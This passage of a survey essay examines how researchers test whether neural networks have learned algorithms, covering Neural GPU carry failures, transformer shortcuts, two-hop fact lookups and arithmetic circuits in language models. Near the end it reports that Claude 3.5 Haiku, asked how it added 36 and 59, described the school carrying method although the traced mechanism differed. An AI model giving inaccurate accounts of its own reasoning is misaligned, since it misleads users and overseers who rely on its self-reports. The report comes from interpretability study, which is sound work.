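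XOR has only four inputs, so there are just 16 pairs of original and replacement inputs to test for each overwritten variable. A larger task would give a false explanation more chances to fail, but only if the researcher restricts how activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that give the same answers, some translation makes the algorithm fit the network.

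The permutation table shows roughly why. If the network has a different pattern of activations for each of the 14,400 pairs, a flexible enough translation can attach any label to each pattern, such as a matrix, a coset or the steps of some method that nobody has thought of. The translation then works like a lookup table and performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

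Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences such as "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to", where the next word should be "Ann". With flexible translations, language models with random weights scored 100% on the overwriting test for an algorithm that solves this task. These untrained models cannot do the task, so the score must have come from fitting the translation.

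The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only linear translations, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not relabel them freely. Most already do this. But some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### A held-out test for explanations

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that such explanations are worthless. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some translation works. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that nobody used to find the explanation.

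Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and says whether both pairs match or both differ. If she has learned a general method with shapes and faces, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the general method was the wrong explanation, however well it fitted her earlier answers. Similarly, a translation fitted to one set of inputs may fail on others.

This reply is harder to apply to a full table, because once a researcher has run all 14,400 pairs, there are no new inputs to predict. Geiger and colleagues themselves say that for one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more an explanation could offer than a working translation. But researchers usually want an explanation to cover more than that, including testable questions such as how the network will respond to damage or further training, or how other networks solve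 the same task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their discussion of standards for explanations with the permutation dispute. They compare how well an explanation fits the data it was built from to a training score, and how well it fits later data to a held-out score. They also prefer explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that one can't easily patch them to fit contradictory results. An unrestricted translation does badly by this standard because one can adjust it to fit almost anything.

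A mechanism check therefore needs its own held-out test. The researcher should fix the explanation and the permitted translations before trying them on new interventions or new networks. Interventions are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them. The same procedure should also fail to support the explanation on a control network where the explanation is known to be false, such as the networks that add modulo 53 or the untrained language models.

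When Wu and colleagues tested their explanation on other sets of permutations, the full description failed to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Some of their findings about individual neurons have so far held for every set they examined, but these findings explain least about how a network reaches its answer.

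## Adding and multiplying numbers of any length: perfect on random tests, wrong on structured ones

Nobody can test a network on sums of every length, so researchers usually train it on short numbers and test it on longer ones. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, trains networks on binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers with 20 to 60. An answer counts as right only if every digit is right.

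As with other held-out tests, a high score rules out memorized answers but doesn't show which numbers the network's method works on.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, designed a network for this kind of test. The Neural GPU places the input symbols in a row of cells and repeatedly updates all the cells in parallel, each from its own contents and those of its neighbours. All cells use the same weights, and the number of rounds of updates equals the length of the input. A network with about 30,000 weights can therefore take an input of any length, and it does more work on longer ones.

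They trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and compared the result with two other recurrent networks, one of which had a stack as extra memory. These are the shares of test answers with every bit right:

| Bits per number | Neural GPU, addition | Stack network, addition | LSTM with attention, addition | Neural GPU, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
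| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Kaiser and Sutskever found no error on any input they tried, and technical limits kept them from going much beyond 2,000 bits.

Each result came from a search over 729 networks with different settings and random starts, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. Choosing a network by its test score is harmless when the test covers a whole finite table, but here almost every input remains untested. A network chosen for its score on long random numbers may still be wrong on unusual ones.

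### Carries that random tests miss

In binary addition, a column with two 1s produces a carry into the next column. If the next column contains exactly one 1, the carry passes through it. In 01111 + 00001 = 10000, the carry starts in the rightmost column, passes through three columns and ends in the fifth.

Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs that got more than 99% of random sums right with numbers far longer than those in training. The networks typically failed, however, on sums where a carry had to travel more than about 20 places.

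A random column contains exactly one 1 half of the time, so a carry passes through k columns with a chance of 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 20 this is about one in a million, and Price and colleagues conclude that random examples will not reveal a failure to carry further than about that. Their estimate is for a single carry, however, and a long sum contains many. A quarter of all columns have two 1s and start a carry, so a random sum of two n-bit numbers contains on average

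(n − k)/4 × 2⁻ᵏ

carries that pass through at least k columns. A million random sums would contain about this many:

| Columns passed through | Chance for one carry | In a million 100-bit sums | In a million 2,000-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,024 | 22,000 | 486,000 |
| 20 or more | 1 in 1 million | 19 | 472 |
| 30 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| 40 or more | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

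Suppose a network adds 100-bit numbers correctly except when a carry runs through 30 or more columns. It would still get 99.999998% of random sums right, and a million random tests would turn up no errors 98% of the time. A 95% chance of catching one would take about 180 million tests. This is consistent with the 3/n bound on undetected errors, because the error rate is tiny. But the network fails on about 10⁵² pairs, which are easy to describe, and anyone who thinks of carries can write one down, such as the binary number made of thirty-one 1s, plus 1.

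The split by length is a weaker test than it seems, because it makes the numbers longer without making the carries much harder. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum typically passes through about nine columns, and ten thousand random 20-bit sums contain around 50 carries at least that long. So most carries in the 2,000-bit test were of lengths that had appeared in training.

Price and colleagues also included sums with long carries in the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20. The resulting networks usually handled carries of that length but failed at length 30.

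### 1,121 networks for the same task

The decimal version makes the same point with many more networks. In decimal, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate rose above 50%:

| Carry length at which most answers are wrong | Share of networks |
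|---|---|
| 7 to 9 digits | 94% |
| 33 digits or more | 5.5% |
| 52 digits or more | 1% |
| 112 digits | the best network |

A random test could hardly separate these networks. One that failed on every carry through nine or more columns would get only about one in 24 million random 100-digit sums wrong for that reason, so it could easily have the same perfect score as the network that lasted to 112 digits.

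Almost no network had a limit between 9 and 33 digits. This gap suggests that training produced two different kinds of solution rather than one solution of varying quality, but confirming that would take a mechanism check. Even the better kind was not correct at every length. The limits of the successful networks roughly followed a power law. Price and colleagues extrapolated it to estimate that they would need 200 million seeds to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

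Multiplication networks also failed on single-digit numbers padded with zeros. Some networks that made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit decimal pairs could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Padding also caused errors on 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4, but not on 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 3 × 5. One network got 38 of the 100 padded single-digit pairs wrong. A random test would almost certainly miss these errors, because only 100 of the 10²⁰⁰ possible pairs are of this kind. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors, but all of the networks failed on long carries.

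Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made success much less dependent on the seed. All five of their networks got more than 90% of the output bits right when multiplying 2,000-bit numbers, and two got more than 99% right. But a 4,000-bit product with 99% of its bits right still has 40 wrong bits. The best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong at that length. Most networks also made a few errors on short products, sometimes on ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins accept that a network has not truly inferred an algorithm until it makes no errors at any length.

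### Counting instead of keeping track

Rare inputs can also reveal that a network hasn't learned the rule for much simpler tasks. In a finite-state task, a network reads symbols one at a time and tracks a state with only a few possible values. For parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 19 such tasks, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million sequences, a negligible share of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible binary ones, so the networks could not have stored the answers. On every task, the best of 20 networks was more than 99% accurate on new random sequences.

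Updating the state once per symbol takes 100 steps, but these transformers had at most 16 layers. They must therefore have used what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a method that needs far fewer steps than there are symbols. For parity, a transformer can use attention to count all the 1s at once and its neurons to convert the count into "odd" or "even". This method can be exact for any fixed length. But the neurons have to learn the conversion from the counts that occur in training, and those are mostly near 50 at the end of a sequence. A million random 100-bit sequences have only about a one-in-four chance of including even one with 75 or more 1s.

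To test this, Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s in the test sequences, and accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half. Accuracy was also lower for counts that were rare in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. Longer sequences may have been harder partly because their later positions were new to the network. Randomly shifting the positions during training removed that novelty and improved the results, but did not make them perfect.

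LSTMs, which process one symbol at a time, remained perfectly accurate on the same tests. So did transformers that output each intermediate state and attended mainly to recent symbols. Liu and colleagues did not fully work out what the shortcut networks compute, so the evidence that they count is mainly this pattern of errors. Testers can still use a guess about the mechanism to choose which inputs to try before anyone has confirmed it.

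### How much longer, and by what standard

Processing the input step by step does not guarantee success at every length either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares two transformers on a task that involves a series of swaps. One applies the same block once per swap, and the other has seven fixed layers. They have the same perfect score at the training lengths:

| Number of swaps | Repeated block, whole answer right | Seven layers, whole answer right |
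|---|---|---|
| Held-out sequences of training length | 100% | 100% |
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 40–80 | near 0% | near 0% |

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers one reason exact solutions are hard to find. It calculates that the volume of weight settings that solve a task exactly shrinks as the length n grows. In one small transformer, this volume shrank in proportion to 1/n³. Normalising one part of the network slowed this to 1/n, and mean accuracy at about ten times the longest training length rose from 60% to about 85%.

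Researchers have used special input formats, position labels and written intermediate steps to help transformers do arithmetic on longer numbers than they were trained on. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that these methods extend transformers' range to 2 to 7 times the training length. In one experiment they cite, networks trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

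The usual criterion behind these multiples is that more than 95% of whole answers are right, which is a low bar for claiming correctness. A network could make easily found mistakes, failing on every sum in which a carry passes through three or more columns, such as 9,995 + 5. It would still count as having generalised to 100 digits, because it would get about 96% of random 100-digit sums right.

### Can any test length be enough?

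For some networks, testing every input up to a certain length would show whether they are correct at all lengths. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study transformers that have no position labels and compute with a fixed number of digits. For any two such transformers, they give a formula for a length C. If the two agree on every input up to length C, they also agree on every longer input. The proof uses a finite-state machine that tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed. This machine never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times, and inputs up to length C are long enough to show all of these changes.

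The result has limited practical use as a test. Parity switches between two states, so transformers of this type cannot compute it for all lengths. Any such C must also grow at least in proportion to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. Nobody could try every input up to a length on that scale.

Henry and colleagues therefore also derive a bound for random training samples. With N random binary strings of up to K symbols, the bound on the error rate at longer lengths is proportional to

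1 / (N × a),

where a is the chance of getting at least C heads in K coin tosses. Suppose C were only 20. With K = 20, a is about one in a million, but with K = 40 it is 56%. Doubling the length would then improve the bound as much as using 590,000 times as many strings. This is a strong argument for training on longer inputs. But the bound limits the error rate on random strings, so it still permits a rare class of failures like the Neural GPU's long carries.

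A machine that can write on an unlimited workspace is even harder to test. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate a sufficient test length for two such machines. For any computer program, we can build two machines that run it for n steps on an input of length n. The machines behave identically unless the program halts within those n steps, in which case they write different symbols at the end. If we could calculate a sufficient test length, we could test the machines up to that length and learn whether they ever differ, and therefore whether the program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. The result does not rule out a proof about two particular machines.

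### What examples alone can teach

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can learn, from examples, every function that a computer can calculate for all inputs. In the setting that Papazov and Flammarion (2025) describe in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, a learner receives inputs with their right answers, one at a time, and every possible input eventually appears. The learner proposes a program after each example. It succeeds if it makes finitely many wrong proposals and then stays with a right one forever.

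For any given learner, an opponent can construct a function that the learner fails to learn. The opponent answers 0 to each input until the learner's current program predicts 0 for the next one, and then answers 1. The learner must eventually predict 0, because "0 from here on" is one of the functions it has to be able to learn. The opponent repeats this forever, so the learner's program is wrong infinitely many times. Yet a computer could calculate the opponent's answers by simulating the learner, so this function is among those the learner was supposed to learn.

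The theorem applies to learners that must succeed on every computable function. It does not rule out learning addition from sums, since a learner that always proposes addition would succeed at once. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that a single learner can succeed on every function with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input length. These functions include addition and multiplication, so Gold's theorem does not explain why Neural GPUs fail on long carries.

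*Differentiable Exact Learning* uses the theorem to argue for richer training data than questions and answers. This is fair as a general motivation, and Papazov and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem does not rule out learning a particular arithmetic algorithm from answers alone. Even when a learner has reached the right program, the examples seen so far may not establish that it is right, because they may not rule out a later counterexample.

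### Training on visible steps

Papazov and colleagues train small networks on records of a hand-written expert program doing schoolbook arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the program reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves to another cell. The records include these actions but not the program's internal state, such as whether it is in the middle of a carry. The network has to predict each action and must learn what to remember.

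The network for binary addition has only 891 weights and learns from 25 records. The researchers trained nine networks per task with different training schedules:

| Task | Training records | Longest training number | Longest test number | Networks passing the structured test at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
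| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The structured test uses numbers made of a single repeated digit, in every combination. These numbers are demanding because the expert adds one digit of the second number at a time. When both numbers are all 1s in binary, adding the first digit causes a carry through the entire other number. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes just over 50 million steps, and the network passes only if it gets every step right.

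A separate random test uses ten pairs of numbers at each length tried. For binary addition, all nine networks passed it at 5,000 digits, but only five passed the structured test. As with the Neural GPU, random tests missed differences between the networks, although the training method was very different.

A perfect score at the training lengths would be even weaker evidence. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine for binary addition that matches every action of the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits, yet stops too early on some longer ones. Even testing every short number would not distinguish the two. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent this false solution, but most of those passed the structured test and so had avoided it. Training seems to favour the solution that also works on longer numbers, though the researchers leave open why.

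### A proof for every length

No test of this kind could establish correctness at all lengths, so Papazov and colleagues extract a small finite-state machine from a trained network and prove that the machine is correct. For binary addition, one of the proofs works like this:

1. The researchers run the network on 100 inputs and record its hidden state at every step. They group hidden states that lie close together.
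2. They merge groups until each combination of a group and a symbol leads to one action and one next group. After removing duplicates, this gives a machine with 22 states.
3. They divide the expert's procedure into 27 phases, such as "propagate a carry", and match the machine's states to them. In 50 small checks, they confirm that the machine writes the same symbol as the expert, makes the same move and goes on to a matching state.
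4. They prove that adding two numbers of any length never leads outside these phases. If the machine and the expert agree at one step, they therefore agree at the next, and so on to the end.

One check covers carries of any length here, because a carry through a million columns repeats the same transition a million times.

Eight such proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a machine that can run any program written for a binary Turing machine. The arithmetic proofs include numbers of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. Neural GPUs failed to multiply 2 by 2 when the numbers had leading zeros. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. The researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite lists of transitions.

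These proofs establish the correctness claim for the extracted machines at every length. They also establish the algorithm claim, because the machines perform the same visible steps as the expert. The inference claim is more modest than it would be for a network trained on sums, because the records contained the digit-by-digit steps of addition and the network had to infer only the hidden states that connect them.

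The proofs apply to the original networks only under further assumptions. For networks whose hidden states the researchers grouped by distance, the assumption is that no further run would change the extracted machine. The only evidence for this is a finite number of runs. The machine for binary addition stopped changing after about 4 of 100 runs, but the one for decimal multiplication was still changing at around run 1,870 of 2,000. Someone who needs products that are guaranteed to be correct should therefore use the extracted machine instead of the network.

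## Two-step lookups: perfect on one held-out split, failing on another

Some tasks combine a rule with facts that a network can only memorise. For example, a network has to memorise that Beth is Ana's mother and that Beth was born in Cairo, but it can then combine these facts to work out where Ana's mother was born. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to answer two-step questions like this directly, without first writing down the intermediate answer, Beth, which they call the bridge entity. The networks became almost perfect on one held-out set but scored zero on another.

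### Two ways to hold out a question

Four facts are enough to show the difference. Each row of this table gives a possible first step and each column a possible second step:

| | Beth's birthplace is Cairo | Beth's employer is Zenith |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's mother is Beth** | Ana's mother's birthplace (training) | Ana's mother's employer (held out) |
| **Carl's teacher is Beth** | Carl's teacher's birthplace (held out) | Carl's teacher's employer (training) |

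The network trains on all four facts by themselves and on two of the two-step questions. The other two questions are *held-out combinations*, which are new to the network, but each fact they need has appeared in a two-step training question.

Now suppose the network trains on the four single facts but none of the four questions. All four questions then test *uncombined facts*, which are facts the network has seen only separately. A person who understood the rule would find both tests equally easy.

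Wang and colleagues used 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000 facts, and kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step training questions. The 40,000 facts make 800,000 two-step questions, about 722,000 of which use only the other 38,000 facts. In the main run, the network trained on 273,600 of those questions, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts.

The network, an eight-layer transformer, fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on held-out combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On uncombined facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

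After long training, the same kind of network generalised to both held-out sets when the task was to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is older. In training, 18,000 facts appeared in comparisons and 2,000 appeared only by themselves, again with 7.2 training questions per combined fact. Transformers can therefore use facts they have only seen by themselves in some tasks, so the failure must come from something particular to two-step lookups.

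### Where each step happens

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with two methods. The *logit lens* applies the network's output weights to activations from an earlier layer, to see which symbol they would produce. *Causal tracing* replaces an activation with one from a different question and checks whether the answer changes. For a question such as "Ana, mother, employer", they found two stages:

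1. By layer 5, the network has looked up Ana's mother. The activations at the word "mother" now represent Beth, while those at "employer" still represent the relation "employer".
2. The layers above combine Beth with "employer" and look up Zenith.

The second lookup can start only after the network has found Beth. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, and the upper layers cannot use what the lower ones store, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact that Beth's employer is Zenith. The lower layers can answer the single-fact question "Beth, employer" without that copy. Training therefore pushes the network to store a fact in the upper layers only if some training question uses it as a second step, and no training question uses an uncombined fact that way.

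On the questions the network got wrong, layer 5 still represented the right bridge entity. The network had found Beth but could not then look up her employer. Its score of zero could not have shown this, because a network that never found Beth would also score zero.

The comparison task needs no second copy because the network looks up both people's ages in parallel in its lower layers, and the upper layers only compare them.

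As in the theory of competing circuits for modular addition, the general method is more efficient than memorising. A network that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step answers, a total of 313,600 items. The two-stage method needs at most 78,000, with all 40,000 facts in the lower layers and copies of 38,000 in the upper ones. As this would predict, stronger weight decay made the networks generalise sooner.

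With more questions per fact, a network must store more to memorise the answers, but hardly more to use the two-stage method. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on held-out combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio of questions to facts increases the storage needed for both methods, and it did not change how far generalisation lagged behind fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data matters here rather than its size, contrary to theories of a critical training-set size.

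### Predicting which questions will fail

If this account is right, an uncombined fact should cause errors only when it is needed for the second step, because the lower layers store every fact. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested questions that mix the two kinds of fact. The networks learned to answer held-out combinations early and questions with an uncombined fact in the first step much later, but they never learned to answer questions with one in the second step.

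Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern after 3.5 million training steps on a dataset of the original size. The last column gives their results for a modified network, which the next part of this section explains:

| First step | Second step | Standard transformer | Transformer with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined fact | Combined fact | 100% | 100% |
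| Uncombined fact | Combined fact | over 80% | 97% |
| Combined fact | Uncombined fact | near 0% | 97% |
| Uncombined fact | Uncombined fact | near 0% | 84% |

A standard transformer with these scores would get about 94% of all 800,000 questions right. More than four in five of its errors would be on questions whose second step uses an uncombined fact, though the overall score alone could suggest a learned rule with occasional random slips.

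Ye and colleagues also ran a more precise test, in which they removed every training question that used certain facts as the second step but still allowed those facts as first steps. The networks failed on the held-out questions that needed those facts second, and their accuracy on other questions did not change. So training questions have to use a fact in the same position as the test questions do, not just in some combination.

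Zhang and colleagues tested the upper layers directly by blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. When they stopped the relation from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the network could still answer most single-fact questions. But when they blocked attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. This supports the view that single-fact training does not teach the upper layers to look anything up.

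Networks succeed at the first step less reliably than the account suggests. Ye and colleagues' networks succeeded when 20% of the facts were uncombined, but not when 50% or 70% were. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that both steps required facts to appear in the right position.

Ye and colleagues propose that the activations for Beth must take the same form whichever fact led to her. Before their networks could use uncombined facts in the first step, the logit lens could already decode the right bridge entity from 81% of the relevant activations. So a network cannot always use an entity that a researcher can read from its activations. The order of the stages may also vary. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) mentions newer results in which the final answer becomes readable before the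 bridge entity does.

### Sharing weights between the two steps

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, an obvious fix is for them to share weights. Wang and colleagues did this with the first four and last four layers, using 12.6 training questions per fact. The network then generalised to facts it had not seen combined in training, though much later than to held-out combinations.

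The held-out sets and the mechanism check provided different information. Wang and colleagues traced the mechanism on 300 training questions, all of which the network answered correctly, so they needed the test on uncombined facts to reveal the failure. The score of zero on that test did not show which repair to try, but the same test later confirmed that the repair worked.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. A four-layer block that ran twice or more learned to use facts that had not been combined in training. A single pass through four layers failed, and so did a standard eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes.

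Zhang and colleagues also tried shared weights on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. When both steps used uncombined facts, accuracy was 66% for a GPT-style network and 62% for a Llama-style one. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper lists the corresponding accuracy for the invented facts as about 60% instead of 84%.

The repair may also need many two-step examples. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network with shared weights on only two or four such examples per fact, and it correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about uncombined facts. But it also got fewer than a third of the held-out combinations right, so it had hardly learned to combine facts.

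Zhang and Chen then changed the design so that the bridge entity enters the second pass in the same form as an ordinary input word. When they trained one version of this network only on the final answers, its accuracy on uncombined facts ended at 99%, averaged over six runs. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train language models, average accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts and usually found the bridge entity, but it increasingly failed at the second step, for reasons they have not found.

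### Changing the data instead

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) dispute that the architecture is the limit. They kept a standard transformer but showed it each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder symbol in front that moved the fact into the position of a second step. On a dataset with 200 entities, accuracy on uncombined facts rose from near zero to 100%. With 2,000 entities, it rose only part of the way before training ended.

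The placeholder had to appear with the combined facts too. When it appeared only with the uncombined facts, the network did not generalise to them. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the uncombined facts to those the network has learned to combine.

Their result is compatible with the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found. In that account, nothing in ordinary training leads a network to store uncombined facts in its upper layers, but the new format may. Venuto and Venuto support their explanation with accuracy tests, so showing whether the upper layers now contain those facts would take a further mechanism check.

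### Larger networks and longer chains

Making the network larger has not closed the gap in controlled experiments. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Only some of these people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's friend. With the best training mixture, the model answered 76% of two-step questions correctly for people who had appeared in such statements and 1% for those who had not, although it gave 82% of the second group's single facts correctly.

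Without the two-step statements, models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights all scored 1% on the second group. Models failed three-step questions for both groups under every training mixture.

Networks that reuse their layers can handle longer chains, at least when every fact has appeared in training combinations. Kohli and colleagues trained such networks on questions with up to 12 steps. The best could answer questions with up to 19 steps if they ran their layers more times than in training. Too many passes made the answers worse, because the right answer's margin peaked and then shrank.

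### The same score with a different mechanism

Even a good score on the harder split may not show how a network reaches its answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training networks with shared weights. One network, trained in the usual way, learned to answer questions about uncombined facts after about a million steps. Another had extra training questions that used each of those facts as a second step. Its accuracy on held-out questions also rose late and reached a comparable level, but the logit lens did not detect the bridge entity in its middle layers.

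That finding alone would be weak evidence of a different method, since the network might represent Beth in a form the logit lens cannot detect. So He and colleagues taught both networks 2,000 new facts and tested them on questions that combined new facts with old ones. Once the first network had learned a new fact, it could immediately use it as the first step. The second memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

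Even the first network failed when the new fact came second. It found the bridge entity but could not complete the lookup without much more training or many more examples. It had succeeded earlier with uncombined facts only after long training that included those facts. A person who hears about Beth's new job can say at once where Ana's mother works, but sharing weights did not give the network that ability.

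## Arithmetic in large language models: accuracy without an enumerable table

For most of the networks described so far, researchers chose the training data and so knew which inputs were new. A large language model learns from a huge amount of text in which sums turn up by chance, in homework answers, price lists and accounts. Nobody held back part of the addition table for testing, and outsiders usually can't search the text to see which sums it contains.

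### Which sums are new to the model

An exhaustive check is still possible for small numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, got 80.5% and 77.2%. Even a perfect score would have supported only the correctness claim, because the training text could easily have contained most of these sums.

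The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark first prompted the models with just "a + b =" and got much better results after adding instructions. People can ask for the same sum in endless ways, so the set of possible prompts is unlimited even for a small table of number pairs.

With longer numbers, testing every pair is impractical, but a random pair is almost certainly new to the model. Two numbers of up to 10 digits can form 10²⁰ pairs, and checking them all at a million sums per second would take about 3 million years. Even if the training text had 10 trillion word fragments and consisted entirely of such sums, at ten fragments each, it would contain only a trillion sums, or one in 100 million of the possible pairs.

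A tester who draws fresh long numbers therefore has little reason to worry about leaks. Reusing questions from a published test is riskier, since the training text may include them along with their answers. Habibi and colleagues cite a study in which methods for detecting such leaks agreed poorly with one another.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. They used only numbers and answers that a model handles as a single token, the unit in which it reads and writes text. For Llama 3, that meant numbers up to 1,000.

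The researchers used causal tracing to find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic. For example, they ran a model on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's activation with its activation from 21 + 17. A few attention heads copied the numbers to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the later layers computed the answer. In the smaller Llama model, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each operation.

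Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Some respond when the first number is even. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns, and the matching neurons each add a little to the logit of 158 until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as neither a general algorithm nor a stored table.

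The paper classed 91% of the selected neurons as heuristics. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated it. Ablation provides stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

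In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually and already produced most of the right answers at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic. They showed no sign of having replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike the general solution in networks that grok.

### Circles of ten and a hundred

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined two of the same models, along with Llama-3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They propose that the models represent a number by its size, along a line, and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 36 and 46 share a position on the first three circles but not on the fourth. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

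To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the activation for the first number in a sum with one from a different sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. The helix worked less well for multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full activation.

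At the end of the prompt, the activations fit a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. But they did not find how the network combines the helices for a and b into the one for a + b, the step that defines Clock. The Pizza algorithm, which uses midpoints instead, also produces waves in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence that the models represent numbers on circles is therefore stronger than their evidence that the models use Clock.

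### One sum, two paths

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The researchers approximated the model with a network of more interpretable units, called features, and traced which ones influenced the answer. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

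When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. A model's description of its method therefore cannot replace a mechanism check.

The model also uses the final-digit step outside this sum. The researchers found the same "6 + 9" feature active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959. Replacing it with the feature for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. But Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Tracing one sum also can't show how many others the model computes in the same way.

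### August plus six

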